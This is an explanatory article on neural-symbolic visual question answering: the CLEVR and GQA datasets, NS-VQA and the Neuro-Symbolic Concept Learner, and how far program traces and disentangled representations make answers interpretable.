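# Disentangled Representations and Symbolic Reasoning in Visual Question Answering: Do They Make the Answers Interpretable?

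## What are visual question answering, symbolic reasoning and disentangled representations?

In visual question answering (VQA), a program receives an image and a natural-language question about it, such as "How many bikes are there?", and returns a short answer, usually a single word. In *VQA* (2015), Agrawal, Lu and colleagues gave the task its open-ended form and collected about 760,000 questions. Some need only recognition ("What kind of cheese is on the pizza?"), while others also need common sense. For example, one might look for glasses to decide whether a person has 20/20 vision. Ten people answered each question, and a program's answer counts as fully correct if at least three of them gave it.

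That score depends only on the answer, not on how the program reached it. One line of research tries to make the steps visible through symbolic reasoning, which here means that explicit rules compute the answer from named things such as "cube", "red" and "left of". Neural networks turn the image into symbols, and a program then works on the symbols. This combination is usually called a neural-symbolic system. Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch (2026), in *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*, call such systems interpretable and transparent, as do many others.

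Whether the systems deserve the description depends a good deal on their symbols, which is why disentangled representations matter here. A disentangled representation is an internal code in which each part carries information about at most one factor of variation (an independent way in which images differ, such as an object's colour or position).

### Why an end-to-end answer is hard to check

An end-to-end network learns all the steps from pixels and words to the answer together. In a typical early design, one network turns the image into a list of about two thousand numbers, another turns the question into a second list, and further layers combine the two and give each possible answer a score. Someone who inspects these steps to find out why "red" scored highest finds only numbers with no labels to say what they represent.

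A high test score does not show that a model has understood the image, because the answer can often be guessed from the question alone. Hudson and Manning (2019) point out in *GQA* that most tomatoes are red and most tables are wooden. They report that models without access to the images could answer half of the questions in the first VQA dataset and 67% of the yes/no questions in its successor. In *CLEVR*, Johnson, Li and colleagues (2016) compare this to Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around him.

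Newer models write out their reasoning, but Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mirage* that neither this reasoning nor a model's score can show whether it used the image. They put visual questions to four leading vision-language models of the time (large pretrained networks that take images and text and produce text) without the images. Across six benchmarks, the models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. The models also described images they had not been given, and these descriptions read no differently from descriptions of real ones. Asadi and colleagues do not conclude that such models never use images. *Mirage Probes* (2026) also starts from the difficulty of telling whether a model used the image, and works around it by comparing each model's responses to a question with and without the image.

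### CLEVR and GQA

Most experiments on neural-symbolic systems use one of two datasets. Johnson and colleagues built CLEVR to leave as few shortcuts as possible. Its computer-generated images show three to ten simple objects on a plain surface. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, large or small, metal or rubber, in one of eight colours. Because software places the objects, the dataset contains a complete and exact description of every scene.

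Software generates the questions too. It picks a program, a sequence of elementary operations such as filter, relate, count and query, and runs it on the true description of the scene to find the answer. A template then turns the program into English. The generator discards questions that have no unique answer and samples the rest so that the possible answers come up about equally often, which leaves roughly a million questions about 100,000 images. This balancing works better for some types of question than for others. A network given only the words of the question named the right colour about one time in eight, which is chance, but still got 42% of the counting questions right. Johnson and colleagues also warn that a hand-crafted system with explicit knowledge of the CLEVR universe might score well and be of no use in the real world.

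GQA keeps the programs but replaces the rendered shapes with about 113,000 real photographs. Human annotators had already described these photographs as scene graphs, which list the objects with their attributes and link them by relations such as "on" or "holding". Hudson and Manning generated 22 million questions from the graphs, with 1,878 possible answers, then reduced them to a balanced set of 1.7 million. For "What color is the apple on the white table?" the program selects the tables, keeps the white one, moves to the apple on it and queries its colour. The balanced questions still contain some clues to their answers. A network that was given only the question reached 41% accuracy, compared with 54% for the best model they tested and 89% for people.

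Hudson and Manning checked models' answers for consistency as well as accuracy. A model that correctly answers that there is a red apple to the left of the plate should also answer that the plate is to the right of the apple. People passed the consistency check 98% of the time, while the best model passed it just over 80% of the time.

### A scene, a question and a table

A small scene in the style of CLEVR will do for most of the arguments. A large red metal cube stands on the left, a small blue rubber cylinder in the middle and a large blue metal sphere on the right. The question is "What colour is the cube left of the blue sphere?", and the answer is red. A scene table lists the objects, with a value for each attribute:

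| Object | Size | Colour | Material | Shape | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large | red | metal | cube | left |
| 2 | small | blue | rubber | cylinder | middle |
| 3 | large | blue | metal | sphere | right |

Real systems store coordinates in the last column. The CLEVR system that Eiter and colleagues use turns each row into a logical fact, so the first row would be roughly obj(1, x, y, metal, red, cube, large).

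A program that follows the whole question has to find the blue sphere, collect everything to its left, keep the cube and read off its colour. But the scene contains only one cube, so a program that skips the sphere and looks for "the cube" also returns red. The CLEVR generator would reject the question for this reason, and Johnson and colleagues call such questions degenerate. The example shows that a correct answer is weak evidence of the steps that produced it.

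The problem remains after the degenerate questions are removed. Johnson and colleagues define the effective question as the shortest version of a program that still gives the right answer for the image. In CLEVR's terms, the full program for the cube question has eight operations and the effective one has four. They found that the models' accuracy on attribute questions had no visible relation to the length of the full program, but fell as the effective question grew longer. *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) shows a related failure in an earlier model that generated its own programs and tended to produce long, wrong ones that still led to the correct answer.

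### Two meanings of "disentangled"

Papers on VQA use "disentangled" in two senses. The first describes a representation in which a single variable responds to changes in a single factor and stays relatively constant when other factors change, a definition that *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) takes from earlier work by Bengio and others. *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* (Whitney, 2016) illustrates this with videos of a room. If the representation has one entry for "lights on or off", flipping the switch changes only that entry, whereas if the representation is a list of pixels, flipping the switch changes all of them.

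The word "disentangled" can also describe a system in which one module describes the image and another computes the answer from that description alone. A plainer name for this design is separation of perception from reasoning. Amizadeh, Palangi and colleagues (2020) use this sense in *Neuro-Symbolic Visual Reasoning* when they write of disentangling "visual" from "reasoning". They call the separation partial when the reasoning module receives object features that no person can read, and full when it receives symbols. Readers understandably confuse the two senses of the word. Yi and colleagues use both in one paper, for the split between their modules and for the scene description that passes between them.

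Separating perception from reasoning makes it possible to test the reasoning module on a true description of the scene and see which errors remain, even if the code is not disentangled. Amizadeh and colleagues found that a neural-symbolic model given the true scene graphs answered 96% of GQA questions correctly, and concluded that the GQA challenge mostly tests perception. *WINE* (2026) reports a similar check on CLEVR. The program-running module of NS-VQA, the system of Yi and colleagues, answered all 1,024 test questions correctly when given the true attributes, and 91.7% when given attributes predicted from the images.

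A system can separate perception from reasoning without using a disentangled code. In an experiment in *Downscaling Intelligence* (2025), one module describes the image in detail in ordinary prose, and a second module answers the question from that description. The separation is complete because the second module never receives the image. But a sentence like "a shiny red cube stands near the edge" mixes material, colour, shape and position, and no fixed part of the text represents any one of them. *VTPerception-R1* (2025) uses "disentangled" even more loosely. It trains a single network to write a description first and then to reason "in a disentangled manner". Because the same network writes both parts, writing the description first does not by itself prevent the reasoning from drawing on the image directly.

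A disentangled code can also exist without a separation between perception and reasoning. Whitney trained a network that stored the angle of a face and the direction of the light in different numbers, so that changing one number re-rendered the face under new lighting. That network has no reasoning module. An answering network could also receive both a perfectly disentangled code and the raw pixels. The code would still be disentangled, but nobody could tell from it what the answer was based on.

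A system that reasons over disentangled representations need not reason symbolically. In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, van Steenkiste et al. (2019) gave representations from 360 encoders, disentangled to varying degrees, to neural networks that solved visual puzzles. A person might be able to read some of those representations, but the networks' computations on them are as opaque as those of any end-to-end system.

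### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

Researchers have not agreed on one exact definition of a disentangled representation. In *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, Ridgeway and Mozer (2018) break the idea into three properties, similar to those Eastwood and Williams proposed independently that year.

Modularity means that each number in the code carries information about at most one factor, such as the cube's colour. A number that rises both when the cube gets redder and when it gets larger is not modular, because it carries information about colour and size.

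Compactness means that the code stores each factor in one number or a few. A code that spreads the cube's size across fifty numbers is not compact, even if those numbers store nothing else.

Explicitness means that a simple rule, such as a weighted sum, can recover the factor from the code. For example, a code represents a cube's colour explicitly if it has eight numbers, one per colour, and the largest marks the cube's colour. The pixels also contain the colour, but not explicitly, because a program has to find the cube before it can read its colour.

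Compactness is much more controversial than modularity, and Ridgeway and Mozer would drop it from the definition. Their example is an object's orientation, an angle θ between 0° and 360°. A single number is the compact choice, but it puts 1° and 359° at opposite ends of the scale even though the two orientations look almost the same. The pair (sin θ, cos θ) keeps them close together but needs a second number. Ridgeway and Mozer add that forcing a network towards the smallest possible code can make training get stuck in poor solutions.

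Less obviously, a code can be explicit without being modular. Let *s* be the cube's size and *r* its redness, on comparable scales, and let the code consist of *a* = *s* + *r* and *b* = *s* − *r*. Simple arithmetic recovers both factors, since *s* = (*a* + *b*)/2 and *r* = (*a* − *b*)/2, so the code is explicit and has lost nothing. But *a* and *b* each depend equally on size and redness. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) uses an evenly mixed code of this kind to show that a code can allow perfect recovery of the factors and still have a modularity score of zero, the worst possible. A network that answers every question about size and colour correctly may therefore have no part that represents size alone.

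The vocabulary varies between papers. Eastwood and colleagues use "disentanglement" for modularity alone and "completeness" for compactness. They also distinguish explicitness (how easily one can extract a factor) from informativeness (how much of the factor the code contains). *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) still uses these four measures to assess interpretability methods.

### Three tests for "interpretable"

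These properties do not cover names or reasoning steps. A claim that a VQA system is interpretable usually involves both, so the properties, the names and the reasoning steps each have to be tested, and passing one test does not guarantee passing another.

The factors have to be separate. If someone repaints the cube blue, only the colour entry in the first row of the table should change.

Each symbol has to represent the property it names. In the example scene, the large objects happen to be the metal ones. Suppose a system's "metal" entry actually responds to size. The system would still fill in the table correctly and count two metal objects. The entry would even carry exactly one factor, but it would be the wrong one, and the error would stay hidden until a small metal object appeared. Some factors also have no ready name. Whitney imagines videos in which every pixel's hue shifts in proportion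 to the number of characters in the object's Arabic name. The most disentangled code for these videos would follow that rule exactly, but most people would find it harder to read than a plain list of objects and colour changes.

The steps a system shows must be the steps that produced its answer. If a system shows the full route by way of the blue sphere but only looked for a cube, its explanation is false, even if its table is flawless and its answer correct. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) tests vision-language models for this kind of gap. In its example, a boy holds a blue umbrella beside a woman who holds a red one. A close-up of the woman's umbrella, correctly read as red, is no evidence about the colour of the boy's. When the question switches to the woman's umbrella, the same close-up should start to favour "red". The experiments measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how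 far the effect of a piece of evidence moved to the newly supported answer after such a switch. A standard way of merging evidence into the decision averaged 0.51, and the paper's own method averaged 0.65.

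## How does a system answer by running a program over a list of objects?

NS-VQA (Yi et al., 2018) is the simplest form of this design. A neural scene parser turns the image into a scene table, a neural question parser turns the question into a program, and an executor runs the program on the table. The executor is ordinary Python code with no learned parts, and it receives only the table and the program, not the image or the wording of the question.

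### Building the table

The scene parser first runs Mask R-CNN, a network for finding objects in images. Mask R-CNN proposes regions that may contain an object and outputs a mask (the pixels that belong to the object), a class label and a confidence score for each region. The parser drops proposals that score below 0.9. It then cuts out each remaining object, pairs the cut-out with the full image for context, and passes both to a second network, a ResNet-34, which estimates the object's 3D position.

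For the scene with the red cube, the blue cylinder and the blue sphere, this gives the three-row table shown earlier, with coordinates in the last column. Such a description takes less than 100 bytes, compared with at least 20,000 bytes per image for networks that keep the picture or its features in memory. It is this small because the parser discards everything the table has no column for, such as shadows and the background, before any reasoning starts.

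### Translating the question

The question parser is a sequence-to-sequence network, a type developed for machine translation. Here it translates English into a list of operations. An encoder reads the question in both directions and produces a vector *e*ᵢ for each word *i*. A decoder then writes the program one operation at a time. At step *t* the decoder computes a vector *q*ₜ from the operation it has just written, and compares it with every word of the question:

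αₜᵢ ∝ exp(*q*ₜ · *e*ᵢ),  *c*ₜ = Σᵢ αₜᵢ *e*ᵢ

The weight αₜᵢ is large when the vector of word *i* points the same way as *q*ₜ, so *c*ₜ summarises the question, favouring the words most useful at this step. A final layer turns *q*ₜ and *c*ₜ into a probability for each possible operation. The word "blue" would probably get most of the weight when the decoder writes the filter for blue objects, but the training does not require this.

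The parser uses only the words of the question, so the image does not affect the program. The parser therefore cannot leave out the sphere, even though the example scene contains only one cube.

### Running the program

The executor has forty operations, which closely follow the functions that Johnson and colleagues used to generate CLEVR's questions. Each operation accepts inputs of certain types and returns an output of a certain type:

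| Operations | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| `scene` | the scene table | list of all objects |
| `filter_color`, `filter_material`, `filter_shape`, `filter_size` (one version for each of 15 values, such as `filter_color[blue]`) | list | list |
| `unique` | list | single object |
| `relate_left`, `relate_right`, `relate_front`, `relate_behind` | single object | list |
| `same_color`, `same_material`, `same_shape`, `same_size` | single object | list |
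| `union`, `intersect` | two lists | list |
| `count` | list | number |
| `exist` | list | yes or no |
| `query_color`, `query_material`, `query_shape`, `query_size` | single object | attribute value |
| `equal_color`, `equal_material`, `equal_shape`, `equal_size` | two attribute values | yes or no |
| `equal_integer`, `greater_than`, `less_than` | two numbers | yes or no |

Johnson and colleagues found that the everyday meaning of a spatial word like "behind" depends on viewpoint and context in ways that are hard to reproduce, so they replaced it with a geometric rule. They project the camera's viewing direction onto the ground, and one object counts as behind another if it lies further along that direction. Similar rules define "left", "right" and "in front". These words therefore have exact meanings in CLEVR, which sometimes differ from what a person would mean by them.

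For "What colour is the cube left of the blue sphere?", a correct program and its intermediate results look like this:

| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `scene` | objects 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | `filter_color[blue]` | objects 2, 3 |
| 3 | `filter_shape[sphere]` | object 3, still in a list |
| 4 | `unique` | object 3 |
| 5 | `relate_left` | objects 1, 2 |
| 6 | `filter_shape[cube]` | object 1, still in a list |
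| 7 | `unique` | object 1 |
| 8 | `query_color` | red |

In steps 4 and 7, `unique` takes the object out of a list that has just one member. These steps are needed because "left of" and the colour query each take a single object as input, rather than a list.

Each operation normally works on the result of the one before it, but a question that compares two things needs two chains of operations. Yi and colleagues work through the question "Is the purple thing the same shape as the large gray rubber thing?" The program first finds the large gray rubber object and queries its shape, which is a cube. A second `scene` operation then starts again from the full list, and the program finds the purple object, a sphere. `equal_shape` takes both results and returns "no".

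### What the training needs

*Neural-Symbolic Visual Question Answering (NS-VQA)* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) trained its scene parser on 4,000 CLEVR-style images, with every object labelled by mask, colour, material, shape, size and coordinates. The original CLEVR images come without masks, so Yi and colleagues rendered new ones with CLEVR's own software. Each image contains three to ten objects, which gives between 12,000 and 40,000 labelled objects in total. They first trained Mask R-CNN and then ran it on the same images. The published code matches each mask that Mask R-CNN finds to the labelled object it overlaps, and these pairs are used to train the second network.

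The question parser learns in two stages. In the first, it learns to reproduce the correct programs for a few hundred questions. CLEVR has 90 question families, each with one program template, and the main version of NS-VQA uses three examples from each, 270 in all.

In the second stage the parser sees many more questions, but only with their answers. It writes a program, the executor runs it, and the parser receives a reward if the answer is correct. The executor's code passes no gradient back to the parser, so the usual way of correcting a network's errors is not available. Yi and colleagues use REINFORCE instead, a method that needs only the reward. If the parser assigns probability *p*(*P* | *Q*) to program *P* for question *Q*, and the program earns reward *R*, the parser's weights move in the direction

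(*R* − *b*) ∇ log *p*(*P* | *Q*)

where *b* is a baseline that makes the updates less noisy. Programs that earn more than the baseline become more probable, and programs that earn less become less probable. The method can only reinforce programs that the parser already writes from time to time, which is why it needs the first stage.

The reward depends on the answer alone, so a wrong program that happens to give the right answer is reinforced as strongly as a correct one. Yi and colleagues give a mild example. For a question about the colour of the thing in front of the brown thing, the parser wrote a program that finds the right object, intersects that result with the list of all objects, which changes nothing, and then reads off the colour. The answer was correct, but they still count this as a failure because the program has unnecessary steps.

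### Accuracy on CLEVR

The number of annotated programs makes a large difference:

| Annotated programs | Accuracy on CLEVR |
|---|---|
| 90 | 74.4% |
| 180 | 89.5% |
| 270 | 99.8% |

These are averages of three runs. The results barely changed when Yi and colleagues started from a different sample of 270 programs, but they varied more with samples of 90 or 180. With 90 programs, the system correctly answered 87% of questions about whether an object exists but only 54% of those that compare two numbers, which is close to the result of guessing on yes/no questions.

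Yi and colleagues report that TbD, the best competing model at the time, reached 99.1% accuracy, but it trained on all of the roughly 700,000 annotated programs. MAC, an end-to-end network with no explicit program, reached 98.9% without training on any of them. People scored 92.6%. By accuracy alone, the symbolic design improved on MAC by less than one percentage point.

NS-VQA's advantage was much larger when there were few training questions. In their conference slides, Yi and colleagues report 91% accuracy after training on 1% of the questions, 44 points more than the strongest competitor, and 99.7% after training on 10%. These comparisons include questions and programs but leave out the 4,000 labelled scenes. NS-VQA learned what "red" and "cube" look like from those labels, so it didn't have to work that out from questions and answers. Part of its advantage therefore comes from extra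 supervision rather than from symbolic reasoning.

Seven years later, the 99.8% was still the highest CLEVR score in the comparison in *Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2025). The survey takes this as evidence that explicit symbols help when the images are simple and a fixed set of programs covers the questions, and CLEVR meets both conditions unusually well.

### What a trace makes visible

The executor in NS-VQA receives only the table and the program, so in a normal run the steps listed in the trace are the computation that produces the answer from the table, not an explanation written afterward.

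This lets a person locate many errors. Suppose someone asks how many cubes are left of the blue sphere, and the system answers "2" instead of "1". The trace might show that `filter_shape[cube]` kept objects 1 and 2. If the second row of the table lists the cylinder as a cube, the scene parser is at fault. If the table is correct but the program contains `relate_right`, the question parser is at fault. A person can check the table against the image and the program against the question without knowing about neural networks.

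A trace can also show that a step made no difference. In the slides, Yi and colleagues run the question "How many cubes that are behind the cylinder are large?" on a scene of five objects. Four objects are behind the cylinder, and all four are cubes, so the filter for cubes removes nothing. The filter for large objects then leaves three. The correct answer is therefore no evidence that the system can tell cubes from other shapes.

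However, the trace doesn't explain how the system produced the table or the program. If the second row wrongly contains "cube", finding out why would require studying the weights of the scene parser, which are as hard to read as those of any end-to-end network. The same is true when the question parser writes the wrong operation.

The table also omits the confidence scores. An object that Mask R-CNN detects with a score of 0.91 gets the same kind of row as one with a score of 0.999, while an object with a score of 0.89 gets no row. Yi and colleagues tried the scene parser, without further training, on photographs of paper boxes and rolls arranged like a CLEVR scene. It described most of the objects correctly but sometimes mistook a shadow for an object. The executor would count such a shadow as an object, and each step of the trace would still be correct given the table.

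*Super-CLEVR* (2022) deals with part of this problem by keeping the scene parser's confidence scores. Its version of NS-VQA treats the score for each object and attribute as a likelihood, multiplies the likelihoods over the steps of the program, and chooses the most likely execution overall. This clearly improved accuracy over the original executor.

### Separate columns, joint classes

Mask R-CNN, which does the first part of the work, predicts an object's colour, material and shape together. It assigns each object to one of 48 classes, one for each combination of eight colours, two materials and three shapes, so "blue rubber cube" and "blue rubber sphere" are separate classes. Yi and colleagues call the scene table a disentangled representation, and it looks like one because it lists the three attributes in separate columns.

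Splitting the label "blue rubber cube" into three words gives separate entries for color, material and shape, but it does not change how the network arrived at the label. In this design, the classes for a blue cube and a blue sphere are as distinct as those for a blue cube and a red cylinder. The network may well have learned an internal feature for blue that both blue classes use, since that would be efficient, but the 48 classes do not guarantee it.

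When someone repaints a red metal cube blue, the change can be made in the table or in the image. Editing the table changes only the colour entry, because each column is stored separately. If the image is edited, the network has to change its output from "red metal cube" to "blue metal cube", but it could output "blue metal sphere" instead if the blue metal objects in its training images were mostly spheres.

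Size is not part of the 48 classes, so it has to come from another network. In Yi and colleagues' code, the second network extracts attributes as well as positions. But giving attributes their own outputs does not ensure that the network separates them either. When Yi and colleagues tested NS-VQA on pairs of colour and shape missing from its training images, it failed because its attribute network had learned to recognise shapes by their colour.

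### Errors, guesses and missing answers

The types in the table of operations let the executor detect some faulty programs. If the question parser leaves out step 4 of the example, `relate_left` receives a list where it needs a single object, and the executor raises an error. Although NS-VQA was designed for transparency, it then picks an answer at random from all the possible outputs of the last operation. Here that operation is `query_color`, so the guess is right one time in eight. For a yes/no question, it is right half the time. Guessing raises the accuracy score slightly, but someone who sees only the answer cannot tell a guess from an answer that the program computed.

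How often this happens depends on the quality of the table. *WINE* ran the official executor on correct programs and predicted attributes, and counted a failed run as an error instead of guessing. The executor returned no answer to about 6% of the questions and a wrong answer to just over 2%. If NS-VQA handles these failures as it handles type errors, its guesses would hide most of the unsuccessful runs in this setting, even though the executor had detected a problem.

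Type checks cannot catch a program that is well formed but answers a different question, so a trace can be executed perfectly and still come from the wrong program. *WINE* also tested such errors, by altering programs so that every type still matched. Some edits replaced one colour with another in a filter, swapped "left" and "right", or changed "greater than" to "less than". When 20% of the programs had one such edit, the official executor's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 78.3%. Reversing one spatial relation in the scene descriptions for 20% of the questions reduced accuracy only to 90.2%. Many questions involve no spatial relation, so this comparison does not show that programs are generally more fragile than scene descriptions.

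A system can also leave a question unanswered. *A Neuro-Symbolic ASP Pipeline for Visual Question Answering* (Eiter, Higuera and colleagues, 2022) keeps the general design of NS-VQA but replaces the Python code with logical rules. A solver looks for a consistent set of facts that satisfies the rules and contains an answer. If there is none, the system returns no answer. The detector chooses among 96 joint classes, because the classes include size. The programs came from CLEVR, so all errors come from the detector. With a well-trained detector, the system answered 97.0% of 15,000 questions correctly and 1.1% wrongly, and left 1.9% unanswered. With a poorly trained one, the figures were 64.4%, 17.6% and 18.0%.

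Eiter and colleagues then let the solver consider more than one label per object. It may use any label whose score is at least

θ = max(μ − ασ, 0)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the detector's top scores, and α controls how many labels pass. Each label with score *s* costs about −ln *s*, and the solver picks the combination with the lowest total cost, which is the one with the highest product of scores. In their example, the detector gives a red cylinder a higher score for blue than for red, and the question is "What shape is the red object?" With only the top label, the scene contains no red object and the question has no answer. With both labels allowed, the solver chooses red, because only then is there an answer, and returns "cylinder".

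With the poorly trained detector and α = 2, this raised correct answers from 64.4% to 84.1%, cut missing answers from 18.0% to 2.4%, and reduced wrong answers to 13.5%. NeurASP, an earlier system that considers all 96 labels for every object, did slightly better with 86.1% correct, but took about two and a half hours to answer the 15,000 questions instead of two and a half minutes.

Letting the solver choose between labels also reduces interpretability, which these figures do not measure. In NS-VQA the table depends only on the image, so it is the same for every question. When the solver can choose between labels, the question also affects which labels it gives the objects. The cylinder is red in the trace partly because someone asked about a red object. If someone mistakenly asked about a green object when there was none, and "green" had a high enough score for some object, the solver could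 produce a trace in which that object is green.

### A vocabulary fixed in advance

Yi and colleagues chose the table's columns and wrote the operations by hand to cover CLEVR's questions. NS-VQA learns to recognise a cube and to translate "how many" into `count`, but it cannot add a column or invent an operation. The paper's first figure includes the question "What is the shape of the object closest to the large cylinder?", but none of the forty operations can find the closest object.

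CLEVR-Humans gives some idea of how much this matters. It has the same images as CLEVR, but people wrote the questions freely. Yi and colleagues trained the question parser first on CLEVR programs and then, with REINFORCE, on the human questions and their answers. They compared it with IEP, the earlier model that writes its own programs and runs them with learned neural modules:

| CLEVR programs used | IEP | NS-VQA |
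|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38.7% | 60.2% |
| 200 | 40.1% | 65.2% |
| 500 | 49.2% | 67.8% |
| 1,000 | 63.4% | 67.8% |
| 18,000 | 66.6% | 67.0% |

NS-VQA did much better when programs were scarce, but its advantage had almost disappeared by 18,000 programs. Its accuracy also stopped improving at about 68%, far below the 99.8% on CLEVR's own questions. Both sets of questions are about the same kind of images, so poor perception probably does not explain most of the difference. Either the parser mistranslated the questions or the operations could not express them. The results do not separate these two causes, and a better parser would fix only the first.

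Yi and colleagues also applied the design to scenes from the video game Minecraft to show that it works elsewhere. They rendered 10,000 images, each with three to six objects drawn from 12 kinds, such as wolves, pigs and trees. The new table has columns for an object's kind, its position on the ground and the direction it faces. The programs also use new operations, including `filter_closest`, `filter_farthest` and `query_direction`. Accuracy rose from 71.1% with 50 annotated programs to 87.3% with 500, and most of the remaining errors involved objects largely hidden behind others.

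The Minecraft system also groups objects into broader categories, and "creature" covers both animals and trees. A person who asks how many creatures there are would probably not expect the count to include trees. The trace would list the right objects under the designers' definition, but a reader would have to know that definition to understand the answer.

Each new domain thus requires new columns, new operations and new labelled scenes. The labels were easy to produce for CLEVR and Minecraft because the software that draws a scene already has a list of its contents, but for photographs, people have to outline and describe the objects. This takes more work than supplying a few hundred programs, so the scene labels are the larger obstacle. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (2019) aims to avoid them by learning from images, questions and answers.

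## Can the concepts and programs be learned from questions and answers alone?

On CLEVR, concepts and programs can nearly be learned from questions and answers alone. Several systems have learned what "red" or "left of" looks like without any labelled attributes, and their accuracy is within about two points of NS-VQA's 99.8%. But all of them started with more than questions and answers. They also replaced either the definite entries of NS-VQA's scene table or the exact steps of its executor with probabilities and learned vectors, which changes what a person can learn from a trace.

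### A vector for each concept

NS-CL, the system in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, keeps the general plan of NS-VQA but has no scene table. Mask R-CNN finds the objects, and a ResNet-34 turns each one into a vector *o* that combines features of the object and the whole image, because words such as "large" depend on what else is in the scene.

Each attribute has a small network of its own that maps *o* into a space reserved for that attribute. The colour space contains a learned vector for "red", another for "blue" and so on, and the shape space contains vectors for "cube", "sphere" and "cylinder". To decide whether object *i* is a cube, NS-CL compares directions in the shape space:

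Pr(object *i* is a cube) = σ((⟨ShapeOf(*o*ᵢ), *v*_cube⟩ − γ) / τ)

The angle brackets stand for cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant γ is the similarity at which the probability is one half, and τ controls how steeply the probability rises with similarity. If γ were 0.2 and τ were 0.1, a similarity of 0.42 would give a probability of 0.90. For a relation such as "left of", NS-CL joins the vectors of two objects and compares the result with a vector for "left".

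*Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu, 2025) describes such a concept as having a symbolic part and a neural part. The symbolic part of "orange" is the expression filter(*x*, ORANGE), which anyone can read and which determines how "orange" combines with other concepts. The neural part, ORANGE, is a list of unlabeled numbers, and the only way to find out what it means is to look at which objects it selects.

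### Running a program on probabilities

NS-VQA's executor passes no gradient back to the networks, so a wrong answer cannot correct them directly. NS-CL solves this with soft execution. A list of objects becomes a mask, which gives each object a number between 0 and 1 for how probably it belongs to the list. The operations become arithmetic on masks:

| Operation | What soft execution computes |
|---|---|
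| filter | for each object, the smaller of its mask value and its probability of having the property |
| unique | each object's odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), divided by the sum of all the odds |
| relate | for each object, its probability of standing in the relation to each possible reference object, weighted by that object's mask value and summed |
| exist | the largest mask value |
| count | the sum of the mask values |
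| query | the objects' probabilities for each attribute value, averaged with the mask as weights |

The scene with the red cube, the blue cylinder and the blue sphere shows how the numbers combine. Suppose NS-CL arrives at these probabilities, which are made up for the example:

| | Object 1 (red cube) | Object 2 (blue cylinder) | Object 3 (blue sphere) |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
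| blue | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| cube | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| sphere | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| left of object 1 | – | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| left of object 2 | 0.90 | – | 0.05 |
| left of object 3 | 0.95 | 0.90 | – |

For "What colour is the cube left of the blue sphere?", the masks are then:

| Step | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| filter: blue, sphere | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| unique | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
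| relate: left | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| filter: cube | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| unique | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The final query gives red a probability of 0.88 and blue 0.07, with the rest spread over other colours.

This trace is more informative than NS-VQA's in that it shows the cylinder's 0.20 for "cube", whereas a scene table would contain only the word "cylinder". But it is otherwise harder to read. The sphere's 0.90 after the first filter is the smaller of two probabilities, and the mask does not show which. The 0.07 for blue also combines two possibilities. About two thirds of it comes from the chance that the cube itself is blue, and the rest from the chance that the cylinder is the cube in question.

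The loss is bigger for counting. If four objects each have a probability of 0.25 of being a cube, their sum is 1, so the soft answer to "How many cubes are there?" is one. The trace doesn't identify any of the four as that cube, and a hard rule that accepts only probabilities above 0.5 would count none. NS-CL can switch to hard operations after training, which makes its trace a series of definite lists again.

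### Learning the words and the programs together

If an image contains one object and the answer to "What colour is the cube?" is "red", training can only improve the answer by moving the object's colour vector and the vector for "red" closer together. With ten objects and a long question, a wrong answer could have many causes, and training spreads the correction over all of them.

NS-CL therefore follows a curriculum. It starts with scenes of up to three objects and short questions about single objects, such as their colour or number. It then moves on to questions about relations between objects, while the vectors for colours, shapes and other properties stay fixed, and finishes with the full range of CLEVR questions and up to ten objects. When scenes of every size appeared from the start, perception was no better than random guessing, and when the questions were not ordered by difficulty,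 training did not converge.

The question parser learns with REINFORCE, as in NS-VQA. Later in training, NS-CL also searches for programs. With perception held fixed, it runs every valid program for a question and keeps those that return the correct answer. Some of these programs are wrong but happen to give the right answer in that scene. NS-CL weights each surviving program by the probability the parser already gives it. Wrong programs fail in other scenes, so the correct one gets more of the weight over many scenes.

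Learning from questions and answers alone worked very well on CLEVR. When NS-CL's programs were run on the true scene descriptions, they gave the right answer to more than 99.9% of the questions. This success depended on having many scenes on which different programs give different answers, which a generator can supply more easily than a collection of photographs can.

### The help that NS-CL still receives

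NS-CL reached 98.9% accuracy on CLEVR with 5,000 training images and no annotated programs. MAC, the end-to-end network, reached the same accuracy when trained on the full dataset, but fell to 67.3% with a tenth of the training images. NS-CL also classified colours, materials, shapes and sizes correctly about 99% of the time. It was less accurate on spatial relations, because no CLEVR question asks directly whether one object is to the left of another.

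Mao and colleagues write that NS-CL needs "no annotations on images or semantic programs". This is true of attribute labels and program labels, but the system has other help:

- Mask R-CNN learned to find objects from 4,000 generated images in which every object had a labelled box.
- The ResNet-34 had already learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. This mattered little, since accuracy fell by less than one point without it.
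- People wrote the operations by hand, as they did for NS-VQA.
- Hand-written rules mark the concept words in each question before the parser reads it, and also mark whether a word names a property, a relation or an attribute. The parser learns how the marked words fit together, but does not have to discover which words matter.
- The curriculum sorts questions by the depth of the program behind them, which CLEVR's generator knows. It also includes a new type of question, such as "What's the number of objects that are left of the cube?", because the original questions taught relations poorly.

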